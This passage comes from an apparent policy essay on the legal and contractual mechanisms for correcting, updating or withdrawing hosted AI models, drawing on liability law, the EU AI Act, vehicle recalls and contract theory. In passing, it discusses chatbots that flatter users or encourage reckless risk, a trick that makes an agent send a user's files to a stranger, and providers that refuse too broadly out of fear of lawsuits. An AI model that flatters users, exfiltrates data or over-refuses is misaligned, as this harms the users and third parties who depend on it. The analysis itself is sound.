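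Users can still organise to some extent. If at least 25 people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitrators hear them in batches of up to 50. A thousand Keep4o campaigners could not have brought a class action, but they could have filled 20 batches, and the expense of handling them might have given OpenAI a reason to settle. In the EU, consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people under both directives, so a ruling on a model change may be more likely there.

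### What a valid clause does for the provider

If a valid contract clause lets the provider change the service, operators cannot legally block a correction, and the provider does not have to pay them to agree to it. Unless the contract promises compensation, operators must cover their own migration costs, even if those costs are large.

Customers can still leave despite the clause, and a right to a refund makes leaving cheaper. If 100,000 Europeans on €240 annual plans left halfway through the year, the provider would have to return €12 million. Article 19 has no general exemption for safety, so a provider could owe some of this money after removing a fault that was hurting other people. The refunds seem fair to subscribers, who would otherwise pay for a service they no longer want, but they also give the provider another reason to delay removing a fault that its subscribers enjoy.

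People outside the contract gain very little from these terms. OpenAI may suspend an account if its use could harm "anyone else", but the contract gives a person at risk no right to demand a suspension. If a chatbot is encouraging a man to take reckless risks, his business partner can't invoke the provider's power to change the model. The provider decides whether to use that power, and it will consider the customers it expects to lose. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 without a court ordering it to.

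## Legal duties to warn, update and recall

A provider's contract usually lets it decide whether to correct a model, but product law can limit its freedom not to. Depending on the country, the law may require the provider to compensate people harmed by a fault, including those who have no contract with it, or may let a regulator order a correction.

### How a duty changes the provider's calculation

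In the earlier worked example, a fix would spare outsiders a loss of 40 but leave the provider 10 worse off, because the provider would gain 20 and lose 30 from departing customers. The provider would make the fix if it expected to owe more than 10 in liability for not making it. If courts awarded full compensation for every successful claim, claims covering more than a quarter of the outsiders' losses would have to succeed for liability to exceed 10. A right to sue may not achieve this if victims can't prove what went wrong inside a model.

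A regulator's order means the provider can no longer wait, and it strengthens the provider's bargaining position with customers. If the law forbids the provider to keep an old model snapshot available, a large operator gains nothing by threatening to leave over its removal. A rival serving a model with the same fault would face the same law.

Liability can also discourage a correction. Suppose people already injured have claims worth 60 against the provider, and a jury would take the fix as an admission, raising their chance of winning from 30% to 50%. Fixing the fault then adds 12 to the damages the provider can expect to pay. If the repair itself costs 10 and leaving the fault would bring a liability of 15, the provider would otherwise gain 5 by acting. The extra 12 turns that gain into a loss of 7, so the provider leaves the model alone.

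Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure taken after the harm to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this. So if a provider claims that nobody could have made its model less flattering, the plaintiff can use evidence that the provider later did.

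California's rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court refused to apply it to strict liability, which holds a maker responsible for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep a jury from hearing about one improvement. In the worked example, the court's reasoning holds only if leaving the fault would cost the provider more than 22.

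The difference could matter in the ChatGPT suits because the killing of Suzanne Adams has led to cases in both state and federal court, as Legal Newsline reported. If both cases reach trial on strict liability, the state jury might hear about GPT-4o's retirement as evidence of a defect, but the federal jury probably would not. OpenAI would presumably answer that it retired the model because few people still used it.

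### Warnings and recalls in American law

Most American law on faults discovered after a sale comes from state courts. The American Law Institute summarised it in its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*.

Section 10 covers warnings. A seller owes one after the sale if a reasonable seller would give it, which depends on four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
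2. It can identify the people at risk and can assume that they are unaware of it.
3. A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The law firm Reed Smith (1998) noted that the duty covers risks nobody knew about when the product was sold. Manufacturers fear the duty because it has no obvious end. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes the two professors who drafted the Restatement as calling it a "monster duty".

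U.S. states differ on whether there is a duty to warn after a sale. Kansas law calls for reasonable efforts to warn, but Illinois rejects the duty, according to Bexis (2024), who writes from the perspective of manufacturers and their lawyers. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire asked the parties before trial to argue whether the state would recognise the duty.

A hosted model meets the second and third conditions unusually well. The maker of a lift truck may not know who owns it after twenty years, but OpenAI can show a notice to every ChatGPT user at the next login. People who use an operator's product are harder to reach, since the provider knows only the operator, which may prefer to play down the problem. Notices to users also don't reach other people at risk, such as the business partner of a man whom the model is urging to take risks. The man himself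 may ignore a warning about flattery, because people who enjoy being flattered are less likely to believe it.

Section 11, on recalls, imposes a much narrower duty on sellers. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically required the recall or the seller had already chosen to begin one, and then only if it carried out the recall unreasonably. So a company that mishandles a voluntary recall can face a claim it would have avoided by doing nothing. Bexis collects decisions refusing a broader duty under the laws of more than thirty states, in cases about products including toasters, crossbows and forklifts. The pattern is clear enough, although many of the decisions come from federal courts predicting how a state's judges would rule.

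Courts give two main reasons for this restraint. In 2009, a Georgia appeal court cited the enormous cost of locating, recalling and replacing mass-marketed products. That reason is weak for a hosted model, which the provider doesn't need to locate, though operators would still pay to migrate. Courts in Kentucky and Kansas instead argued that agencies can weigh the costs and benefits of a recall better than a jury can. This reason applies equally to AI, but it depends on a suitable agency existing. Congress has given regulators recall powers over cars and medical devices, but no comparable power designed for general-purpose models.

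In California's leading case, *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), the state supreme court held that a company was not liable for failing to withdraw an over-the-counter medicine. The Food and Drug Administration had decided that warnings were enough while researchers studied the suspected risk, and the court gave that judgement serious weight. No agency has made a similar judgement about GPT-4o for a court to defer to.

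People injured by a hosted model may also be able to avoid section 11. A demand to recall a car concerns something the maker has already sold, whereas the provider of a hosted model supplies it again with every answer. Someone injured six months after the provider learned of a fault could argue that the provider was still distributing a defective product on the day of the injury. That is an ordinary defect claim, which doesn't depend on a duty to recall. The argument seems sound, but it only works if the law treats the model as a product.

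### Whether a chatbot is a product

Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software and other intangible goods as products for strict liability. The main contrary ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, allowed a defective design claim to proceed from a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after using Character.AI.

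According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), Conway followed other courts that, in suits over addictive social media, had looked at how the design of a service works instead of asking whether software in general is a product. She accepted the app as a product so far as the claim concerned defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it. That distinction is hard to draw for a language model, because training makes flattery part of the design but the flattery reaches the user as words.

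The ruling only allowed the case to proceed. The parties then settled, which ended the case before an appeal court could examine the reasoning, as scenarica points out in *the warning label*. Other companies still dispute the point. In a case a father brought over his son's suicide, Google argued in a May 2026 motion that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

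It is still unclear whether an American provider would be strictly liable for leaving a fault in place. The 12 coordinated ChatGPT cases could produce a firmer answer.

### Europe's liability for missing updates

European lawmakers have decided by statute that software is a product. The new Product Liability Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. Its preamble names AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. The directive excludes information, so a provider could still argue, as in *Garcia*, that a claim really concerns the content of an answer.

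The injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court will presume it unless the provider rebuts the presumption. Courts can also order the provider to disclose evidence. These rules raise the share of victims who win their claims, and that share determined the provider's decision in the worked example.

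Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Manufacturers have control for as long as they can supply updates, so a provider that hosts a model keeps control until it shuts the model down.

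According to its preamble, the directive imposes no duty to provide updates. A provider may leave a fault unfixed, but it must pay for resulting injuries if the fault makes the product defective. This makes fairly good economic sense, because the provider still decides whether a fix is worth making and bears more of the cost of deciding wrongly.

Suppose a provider launches a model in January 2027. In March, researchers publish a method that reveals the model's tendency to recommend dangerous drug combinations, and in June a user falls ill after following such a recommendation. The directive gives manufacturers a defence if the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but the user can reply that the published method made this one discoverable from March. The provider's own knowledge is irrelevant. Whether the defence covers an injury in February is less certain,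 because the preamble applies the test to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. Member states may withdraw the defence for some kinds of product.

Liability is harder to assign when a customer pins a snapshot. Suppose the provider releases a corrected version in April, but the company behind a health app stays on the January snapshot, and the June injury happens in its app. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer shouldn't be liable for the lack of a safety update that the product's owner failed to install. The provider would argue that the app company failed to install the update. But the provider was still running the old snapshot and could have shut it down, so its claim that it had no control is weak. The injured user could probably sue both companies, each for the full amount, and leave them to divide the damages. Both companies therefore have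 reason to shorten the time an unsafe snapshot stays in use.

In Europe, corrections can count against a provider more easily than under Rule 407. A court must consider any recall or other safety intervention when it judges whether a product was defective. Ordinary upgrades are protected, because releasing a better version can't by itself prove that the old one was defective. A provider deciding whether to withdraw a model in an emergency still has to consider how a court will view that decision, although leaving the model available also exposes the provider to new claims.

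The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Any natural person can claim, whether or not she used the product. This would help outsiders in a case like Suzanne Adams's if the same facts arose in Europe under the new rules. A business partner who only loses money can't claim, because the directive excludes pure economic loss, and an operator can't use it to recover the expense of migrating. Contract terms can't limit the provider's liability to an injured person, so a cap like the one in OpenAI's terms outside Europe would have no effect on these claims.

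All this applies only to products placed on the European market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. Models released before then, including GPT-6 Astra, may stay under the older law unless a later change is substantial enough to make them new products. Providers could therefore face clearer liability for a corrected successor than for the faulty model it replaces. This gives them a small incentive to make only light changes to old models, though the incentive will fade as they retire those models.

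### Patching, correction and withdrawal under other EU laws

Three other EU laws contain actual duties to correct.

| Law | Trigger | Who must act | What they must do | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Directive, Article 8 | A consumer contract for a digital service | The business that supplies the consumer | Supply the updates, including security updates, that keep the service in conformity | January 2022 |
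| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Attackers exploit a vulnerability, or a severe security incident occurs | The product's manufacturer | Warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, patching | A vulnerability during the product's support period | The product's manufacturer | Repair it without delay and supply security updates, normally free and for at least five years | 11 December 2027 |
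| AI Act, Article 20 | The provider has reason to think that a high-risk system breaches the Act | The high-risk system's provider | Immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority finds that an AI system presenting a risk breaches the Act | The company the authority orders to act | Correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days | 2 August 2026 |
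| AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission needs to enforce the rules on general-purpose models or finds a serious systemic risk | The model's provider | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 2 August 2026 |

The Cyber Resilience Act concerns weaknesses that attackers can exploit. These could include a trick that makes an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger, but not a model's tendency to flatter its users. The Act covers software products and the remote processing they need to work, so it may cover the model behind a phone app but not the same model on a website. Services that customers reach only through the web generally fall under separate cybersecurity rules. A breach of the Act can also support a claim for damages, because it may count as a product defect under the new liability rules, as heise online's *Software providers beware* explains.

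Article 20 is the closest thing in European law to a general duty to correct AI systems, but lawmakers postponed it in July 2026 along with the other duties for high-risk systems. High-risk systems are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applicants or pricing health insurance, and those that serve as safety components of certain products. A general chatbot that flatters its users isn't normally high-risk.

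Under the Act, an operator can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting a general-purpose system to one of the listed uses. Suppose an insurer does this to price health policies and discovers in 2028 that the model overcharges people with a particular illness. The insurer must act at once, but it can't retrain the model. It can switch the system off, add a filter, or ask the developer for help. The developer, knowing the insurer faces a legal deadline, could ask a high price. The Act reduces this risk of hold-up by requiring the developer, as the original provider, to cooperate, but that duty doesn't apply if the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. A careful insurer would agree on the price of such help before building anything.

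The AI Act's definition of "recall" suits hosted models better because it includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. The Act uses "withdrawal" to mean stopping a system's further supply.

Before using its powers under Article 93, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and may accept binding commitments instead of ordering a measure. This allows for a repair that disrupts customers less than a withdrawal would. It also gives the provider room to bargain, and the provider could cite thousands of dependent businesses as a reason for leniency. Some of the harm to those businesses would be real, and the Commission should consider it. The people at risk from the model have no guaranteed place in the dialogue.

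### Tesla's recall by software update

The car industry has more experience with such bargaining. On 13 August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. Autosteer is part of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance package and requires the driver to stay attentive. NHTSA eventually concluded that Tesla's weak checks on drivers' attention were inappropriate for such a permissive system, and it identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

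Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes seven weeks of meetings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), starting in October 2023, about the agency's findings, its wish for a voluntary recall and the software remedies Tesla proposed. On 5 December Tesla agreed to a recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles. The software remedy made alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver turned Autosteer on, and eventually suspended drivers from the feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

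Tesla began sending out the free update about a week later, and owners did not need to visit a garage. It had remedied 90% of the vehicles by the end of March 2024 and nearly 99% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The investigation and negotiation had taken almost 28 months. Once a maker can send repairs over the air, most of the delay comes from establishing that a defect exists and agreeing on a remedy, and the same would be true of a hosted model.

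High completion rates show that the cars received the software, but not that it made them safer. On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's remedy for recall 23V838 was adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 20 crashes and cites concerns from the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. According to Tesla, owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. The agency also asked why Tesla had left other, apparently related updates out of the recall.

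A remedy that drivers can turn off resembles a default that operators can override. It preserves a convenience customers like and leaves the risk with other road users, who weren't consulted. The public documents don't show whether Tesla negotiated this option or designed the remedy badly. But a regulator has reason to accept a weaker remedy than it might eventually be able to order if doing so secures a quick voluntary recall and avoids having to prove a disputed defect.

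Waymo's robotaxis are closer to a hosted model, because the company owns the cars and can update them all. In the autumn of 2025, some of its cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation: Waymo had designed the software not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, so the software could treat a waiting car as an obstruction and move it. That rule was sensible in ordinary traffic, but here it overrode the more important rule to stay stopped for a school bus.

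Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November and announced the recall in December, so the recall formally recorded a completed repair. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations had come after the supposed fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. It also favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports. That position is reasonable if every minor update needs a filing. But this recall was still useful, because without a declared defect and remedy the regulator would have found it harder to hold Waymo to its claim that the problem was solved.

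The agency doesn't insist on a recall for every fault. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of a Tesla feature that moves parked cars by remote control, after finding mostly minor, low-speed collisions and no reported injuries. Tesla had already improved the feature through several updates. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, the agency expressly did not rule out a safety defect and kept the right to act later.

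### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a medical device normally needs the FDA's permission before making a significant change to it. This is a problem for software that learns from data, which may need retraining often. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

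Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, a predetermined change control plan has three parts. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another.

To take an invented example, a plan for software that looks for strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version catches at least 95% of strokes and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans. A version that catches 96% of strokes and raises false alarms on 8% of healthy scans could go to hospitals without a new application, but one that catches only 93% of strokes could not, even if it halved the false alarms. Teaching the software to find tumours would also require a new application because it would give the software a new purpose.

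Before buying the software, hospitals also learn how it may change. By Hart and Moore's reasoning, they should feel less cheated when it does. But a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. If the software turned out to miss strokes in patients with metal implants, and fixing this required a new method of reading scans that the plan didn't mention, the maker might have to restrict the product while seeking approval for the fix.

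The approach suits devices with one purpose and a measurable standard of success. A general-purpose model has neither, so no single threshold could rule out regressions like those Xu and Wu found. Under a related provision of the AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning in use do not need a new compliance assessment for changes that the provider specified and documented at the first one. Other significant changes to high-risk systems can require a new assessment.

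### When one duty makes another harder to meet

Suppose a company sells a health chatbot to consumers in Ireland and advertises that it will help them plan changes to their medication. The company then discovers that the chatbot sometimes produces a dangerous schedule. The quickest safe remedy is to make it refuse every question about doses, but this removes the function subscribers paid for.

The company owes its subscribers a safe service and the features in the contract. If it can't yet deliver both, it can disable the function and offer a lower price or a refund. The duties are compatible, since no law requires the company to keep producing dangerous schedules, but together they make the correction more expensive.

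A broad refusal can also hurt people. Someone who would have learned from the chatbot that two of her medicines are dangerous together now gets no answer. Liability law is unlikely to cover any resulting injury, because injuries are much easier to trace to bad advice than to withheld advice. A provider that fears lawsuits will therefore tend to refuse too much.

Warnings can conflict with security, because a provider that tells every user how somebody bypassed a model's safeguards also tells attackers. The Cyber Resilience Act partly avoids this by requiring manufacturers to report first to public authorities, and by letting them delay publishing details of a vulnerability until users have had a chance to install the patch. Once a provider has repaired a hosted model everywhere, it doesn't need to wait for users to install anything, though operators on older snapshots may remain exposed.

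### Whether an authority has recalled a general-purpose model

No authority appears to have ordered the recall of a general-purpose model under product-safety law or the AI Act. The Commission has had its powers under Article 93 only since August 2026.

The closest American case is the order concerning Claude Fable 5, but it applied only to foreign nationals. It was issued on national security grounds, and no injured user had requested it.

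Italy's data protection authority came close to ordering a recall in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks and restored it after adding privacy notices and age checks. The order concerned privacy and the protection of minors and applied only in Italy, so the model stayed in service elsewhere.

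Both governments used powers that Parliament or Congress had not designed for correcting models, and both cut off people whom the alleged fault didn't affect. An order under Article 93 could be narrower, since the Commission can ask for a specific mitigation before it considers a withdrawal. If it did order a withdrawal, it would have to decide how long hospitals, insurers and other operators could keep using the model while they switched to another. The AI Act sets no standard notice period.

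## Ways to keep a deployed system correctable

Before either side depends on the other, a provider and its customers can agree on how the provider will correct the model. The agreement should protect people who invest in the system while letting the provider remove a dangerous fault without first paying for anyone's consent. It should therefore neither rule out all changes to the model, which would prevent correction, nor let the provider change anything at any time, which would leave those people's investment unprotected.

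### Long notice with a safety exception

The simplest compromise is for providers to promise long notice of ordinary changes but remain free to act immediately against dangerous faults. Providers' notice policies already have exceptions for safety, but the provider decides what counts. A narrower exception would list the grounds for acting, such as credible evidence that the model could cause serious injury or expose private records, and would exclude cost and style as grounds. It would also limit the provider to the least disruptive measure that controls the danger. If a model gives wrong drug doses, for example, the provider could disable its answers about drugs and leave the rest running.

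If the provider had to prove that the exception applied before acting, the customer could demand payment for not delaying the correction. The provider should therefore act first, and an independent reviewer should decide afterwards whether the exception applied. If the exception did not apply, the provider would owe compensation. The reviewer should ask whether the evidence available at the time justified acting, even if the fault later proved harmless. Otherwise a cautious provider would wait for certainty while people were being harmed.

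### Migration credits as hostages

A payment agreed in advance can protect an investment. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) develops a model, first published in 1983, in which a supplier must invest in special equipment before it knows whether the buyer will confirm the order.

As an invented example, suppose the equipment costs 12 and making the product costs another 20. The product is equally likely to turn out to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the buyer. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge 40 to break even. The buyer then cancels whenever the product is worth less than 40, even if it is worth more than the 20 it would cost to make.

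If the buyer instead agrees to pay 12 for cancelling, the supplier can break even at a price of 32. The buyer now takes the product whenever it is worth more than 20, because cancelling would cost 12. Its average gain rises from 18 to 20. Williamson calls the promised 12 a hostage, which the buyer offers in return for a lower price.

An operator invests in a deployed model that the provider may later want to retire. If moving off a snapshot early would cost the operator $90,000, the provider could promise the operator a credit of that amount for an early retirement. The provider would then retire the snapshot early only if it gained more than $90,000 by doing so.

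This works for commercial retirements but not for safety corrections, because the credit doesn't reflect harm to outsiders. A provider that would gain $50,000 by removing a fault but have to pay $90,000 to do so would leave the fault in place, even if it was costing other people millions. Exempting safety corrections from the credit would remove that problem but tempt the provider to describe every retirement as a safety measure. It may be better to make a payment due once the provider or a reviewer confirms a serious fault, whether or not the provider has withdrawn the model. Acting quickly would then cost the provider nothing extra. The provider would still have a reason to avoid confirming faults, so the operator also needs the right to call in the reviewer.

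Williamson notes that one side may misstate what it has invested, and that gaps in the contract leave room for haggling. He also warns that the holder of a hostage may contrive a breach to keep it. If a king must offer one of two equally loved daughters as a hostage simply to prove his good faith, Williamson suggests he send the ugly one, because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. The equivalent for an AI provider is a payment that it loses but the operator does not receive, such as a contribution to a fund for injured patients. That would discourage needless retirements without tempting the operator to provoke one, but the operator would have to pay for its own migration.

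The choice of legal remedy also matters. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) studied when simple fixed-price contracts, backed by ordinary legal remedies, lead people to invest efficiently. They found that expectation damages, which pay the victim of a breach what performance would have been worth, work poorly when both sides need to invest. Their analysis supports wider use of specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promised. But such an order would keep a faulty model running, so contracts should rule it out when the provider acts for safety reasons, even if damages protect the operator's investment less well.

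### Dedicated capacity with compulsory safety fixes

An operator that can't keep to the provider's upgrade schedule may be able to rent reserved computing capacity and stay on an older version, as some of OpenAI's customers can. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the contract can divide the control rights so that the operator decides when to accept ordinary upgrades, while the provider keeps the right to add filters, disable functions or shut the copy down if it becomes dangerous. The operator should not be able to buy that right from the provider, since much of the harm would fall on other people.

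Each old version adds to the provider's work. If its customers use eight versions, it may have to test a repair eight times in a day. Retraining all eight versions that quickly is unrealistic, so the emergency measure will usually be a filter or a restriction. A fixed end date for each reserved copy would keep the number of old versions manageable.

### Second sources

A monopolist can sometimes gain by inviting in a competitor. Customers who must pay to set up a new product fear hold-up because the seller can't credibly promise to keep later prices low. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, show that the seller can earn more by committing itself to later competition when set-up costs are large. When these costs are small, it can typically earn as much without committing itself on price.

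For years, chip makers protected customers from depending on one supplier by letting other firms make the same chip. In the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision Oral History Panel* (2008), four former Intel executives describe the practice. Customers wanted a second source because production was unreliable and demand was hard to predict. The second source also gave them some price competition. But Jack Carsten, one of the four, says chip makers preferred "paper sources", firms that announced a product but never managed to ship it.

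Even sincere arrangements failed. The Texas company Mostek agreed to make Intel's 8086 chip and then defected to a rival design from Motorola. Siemens and Fujitsu couldn't build the 8086 even with Intel's help. Under pressure from IBM, Intel signed an agreement with AMD in 1982 under which the two companies would exchange designs, valued by their complexity. Intel came to think that this formula rewarded AMD for making chips large and complicated, and it rejected what AMD offered. (AMD thought Intel was simply refusing products it had not designed.)

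Intel kept production of its next major chip, the 386, to itself and offered customers a second Intel factory instead. That protected them against a breakdown at one plant but not against Intel's prices.

A model provider could license several cloud companies to run the same version of its model. This would protect operators against one host's outages or price rises, but a host could keep running a faulty version after the provider had withdrawn it. The licence should therefore require every host to install an emergency fix or stop serving the model by the same deadline.

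A rival's model is a less exact substitute. Dave House, who ran Intel's microprocessor business, notes that AMD's later chips ran the same software as Intel's but no longer fitted the same circuit boards. A rival language model may not even work properly with prompts written for the original model. An operator that has named a backup model but never tested it cannot rely on it as a replacement.

### Interfaces, tests and staged releases

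Providers can also limit how much of a system's behaviour operators rely on. A stable interface might guarantee that a refund amount arrives as a number in a named field, while leaving the provider free to change everything else. The retailer's parser would then keep working if the model's wording changed. But the field could still contain the wrong amount, so the operator would need to test whether the model decides refunds correctly as well as whether it follows the format.

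Tursio, the company that moved its search software between GPT versions, expanded its test set with questions that had failed before and with more naturally worded versions of its questions. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that staff still had to check the questions by hand, and that too few of the questions combined several tables of data. Chishti and colleagues recommend recording the model version and time of every test, which would help an operator show when a change began.

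Providers could save operators some of this work by publishing what each version does worse. Chishti and colleagues say that providers publish release notes but rarely disclose regressions. Some providers have done so in part. In 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had affected Claude Sonnet 4, including a routing error that at its worst affected 16% of requests. In its guide to GPT-4.1, quoted by Tripathi and colleagues, OpenAI warned developers that the model followed instructions more closely and was less likely to infer unstated rules. A fuller report would list the tasks that had become reliably worse, using repeated trials like Xu and Wu's. It still could not cover tasks that only one operator uses. Providers would also have reason to play down their failures, so outside testers should be able to repeat the trials.

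A staged rollout sends a small share of requests to the new version first. For example, an operator might handle 10,000 requests a day and release a version with a fault that affects one in 1,000. If the new version handles 1% of requests, the fault has about a 10% chance of appearing on the first day. At 10% of requests, the chance is about 63%. Somebody still has to notice the fault when it appears.

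If the current version has a dangerous fault, the provider should restrict the faulty function everywhere at once, then introduce the repaired version in stages. The operator's software also needs a safe fallback, such as a member of staff or another tested model. If it falls back on the version the provider has just restricted, the fault will return.

### Varying behaviour on purpose

The programming language Go discourages accidental dependence on behavior it does not guarantee. A map in Go stores values under labels, with no guaranteed order, and Go deliberately varies the order each time a program goes through the map. A program that relies on one order will therefore probably fail in testing, long before the dependence could obstruct a change to Go itself.

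A model provider could offer a test mode that varies the openings, layout and order of points in an answer without changing its substance. The retailer whose classifier looked for "You're right" might then have found that it depended on that phrase before its customers lost refunds. Ordinary randomness in a model's wording isn't enough, because the phrase still appeared nearly every time.

In live use, this variation would annoy people and could be dangerous where staff expect to find information in a particular place. It also protects only against dependence on features that the provider thought to vary.

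### Helping users through a change

Users can't run a staged rollout of an AI companion, but a provider can tell them how long a model is likely to last. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* notes that the company has historically deprecated most models about a year after release. This information would be more useful in the menu where people choose a model than on a support page they may find only once the model is due to be deprecated.

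Anthropic suggests that users try newer models as soon as it announces a deprecation, and compare them on the kinds of conversation that matter most to them. Users can also turn on memory, let the new model search their past chats, and set up projects with instructions and background. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again one day in some form, which its policy of preserving weights would allow.

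None of these measures stops the provider from withdrawing a model, but some could bring back the fault the provider was trying to remove. If a user asks the new model to write instructions based on their favourite conversations with a flattering older model, it may write an instruction to flatter them. Providers can let users restore warmth or a familiar format but refuse to restore the older model's agreement with reckless plans.

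Extending access to an old model for a limited time is appropriate when the model is safe and the provider is replacing it for commercial reasons. The provider should announce the end date when it announces the extension, which OpenAI did not do when it brought GPT-4o back. If the model is dangerous, users can keep a readable copy of their conversations but should not be able to get new replies.

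There is little direct evidence that such measures reduce distress. Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model, but did not test them. Lai cites research on ordinary software which suggests that people adapt better when they can opt in to a change and control its settings, but this may not apply to losing a companion. Advance notice might also bring some distress forward instead of reducing it, as the late rise in sadness in Kirk and colleagues' experiment suggests.

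A provider could test this the next time it routinely retires a model. It could offer a randomly chosen group of users a longer period with access to both the old and new models, along with help moving their history, then compare their wellbeing with other users' for several months. Counting complaints would not be enough, because some people grieve without posting about it.

### Switching rights under the EU Data Act

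The EU Data Act gives customers of cloud services a legal right to switch. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* reproduces the rules, which require providers to remove obstacles to moving to another provider's service of the same type, or to the customer's own computers. According to Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act*, customers must be able to start switching with no more than two months' notice. DLA Piper (2025) adds that they can do so whatever minimum period they agreed to, even in contracts that predate the rules. (A draft reform from April 2026 would exempt some of those older contracts.)

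Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge for a switch only what it costs to carry out, as RPC's *The EU Data Act is live* explains. After that, it may not charge for switching, including moving the customer's data out. The ban does not apply to services that are mostly custom-built for one customer.

The Act still allows a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Switching Under the EU Data Act* defends this as protection for providers that gave discounts or invested heavily at the start. Such a penalty is a fair way to address hold-up by the customer, but RPC finds almost no guidance in the Act on what "proportionate" means. A penalty equal to the entire remaining spending commitment would make the right to switch nearly worthless.

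The EU Data Act probably covers operators that buy access to a hosted model through an API, though this is not settled. The Act applies to on-demand network access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. Commission guidance suggests that a music-streaming service is not covered because its customers are buying music, not computing. Oxford Law Blogs argues that a business paying by the amount of text processed is in substance buying computing, so such an API is hard to exclude. By the same reasoning, an ordinary chatbot subscription looks closer to music streaming. The guidance isn't binding, and the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) carries a notice that it does not represent the Commission's official position.

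Even if the Act applies, it can't make two models behave alike. Langer (2026), in *EU Data Act*, argues that proprietary interfaces and data formats lock customers in for longer than fees do, and prompts tuned to one model's behavior are even harder to transfer. The Act gives customers a right to switch providers but not to keep an old version of a model, so providers remain free to correct their models. It can still make providers less willing to correct a fault if customers who liked it find it easier to switch.

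### Terms for a hospital

A hypothetical hospital uses a hosted model to draft discharge letters and medication lists for 200 patients a day. It needs six months without routine changes, because training staff and checking the software take that long. The provider must be able to stop a dangerous fault within a day. The hospital and the provider could agree on these terms.

| Term | Protection for the hospital | Room for correction |
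|---|---|---|
| Fixed version for six months, with its successor available for the last three | Time to test and train staff | Ordinary upgrades wait, but safety measures do not |
| $90,000 credit for early retirement on commercial grounds | Covers the cost of moving early | No credit is due for a justified safety measure |
| Emergency right to filter, disable or shut down | Provider must phone a named person and choose the least disruptive effective measure | Provider acts within 24 hours without consent |
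| Review within 14 days | Provider pays the credit if it had no reasonable safety grounds | The faulty function stays off during the review |
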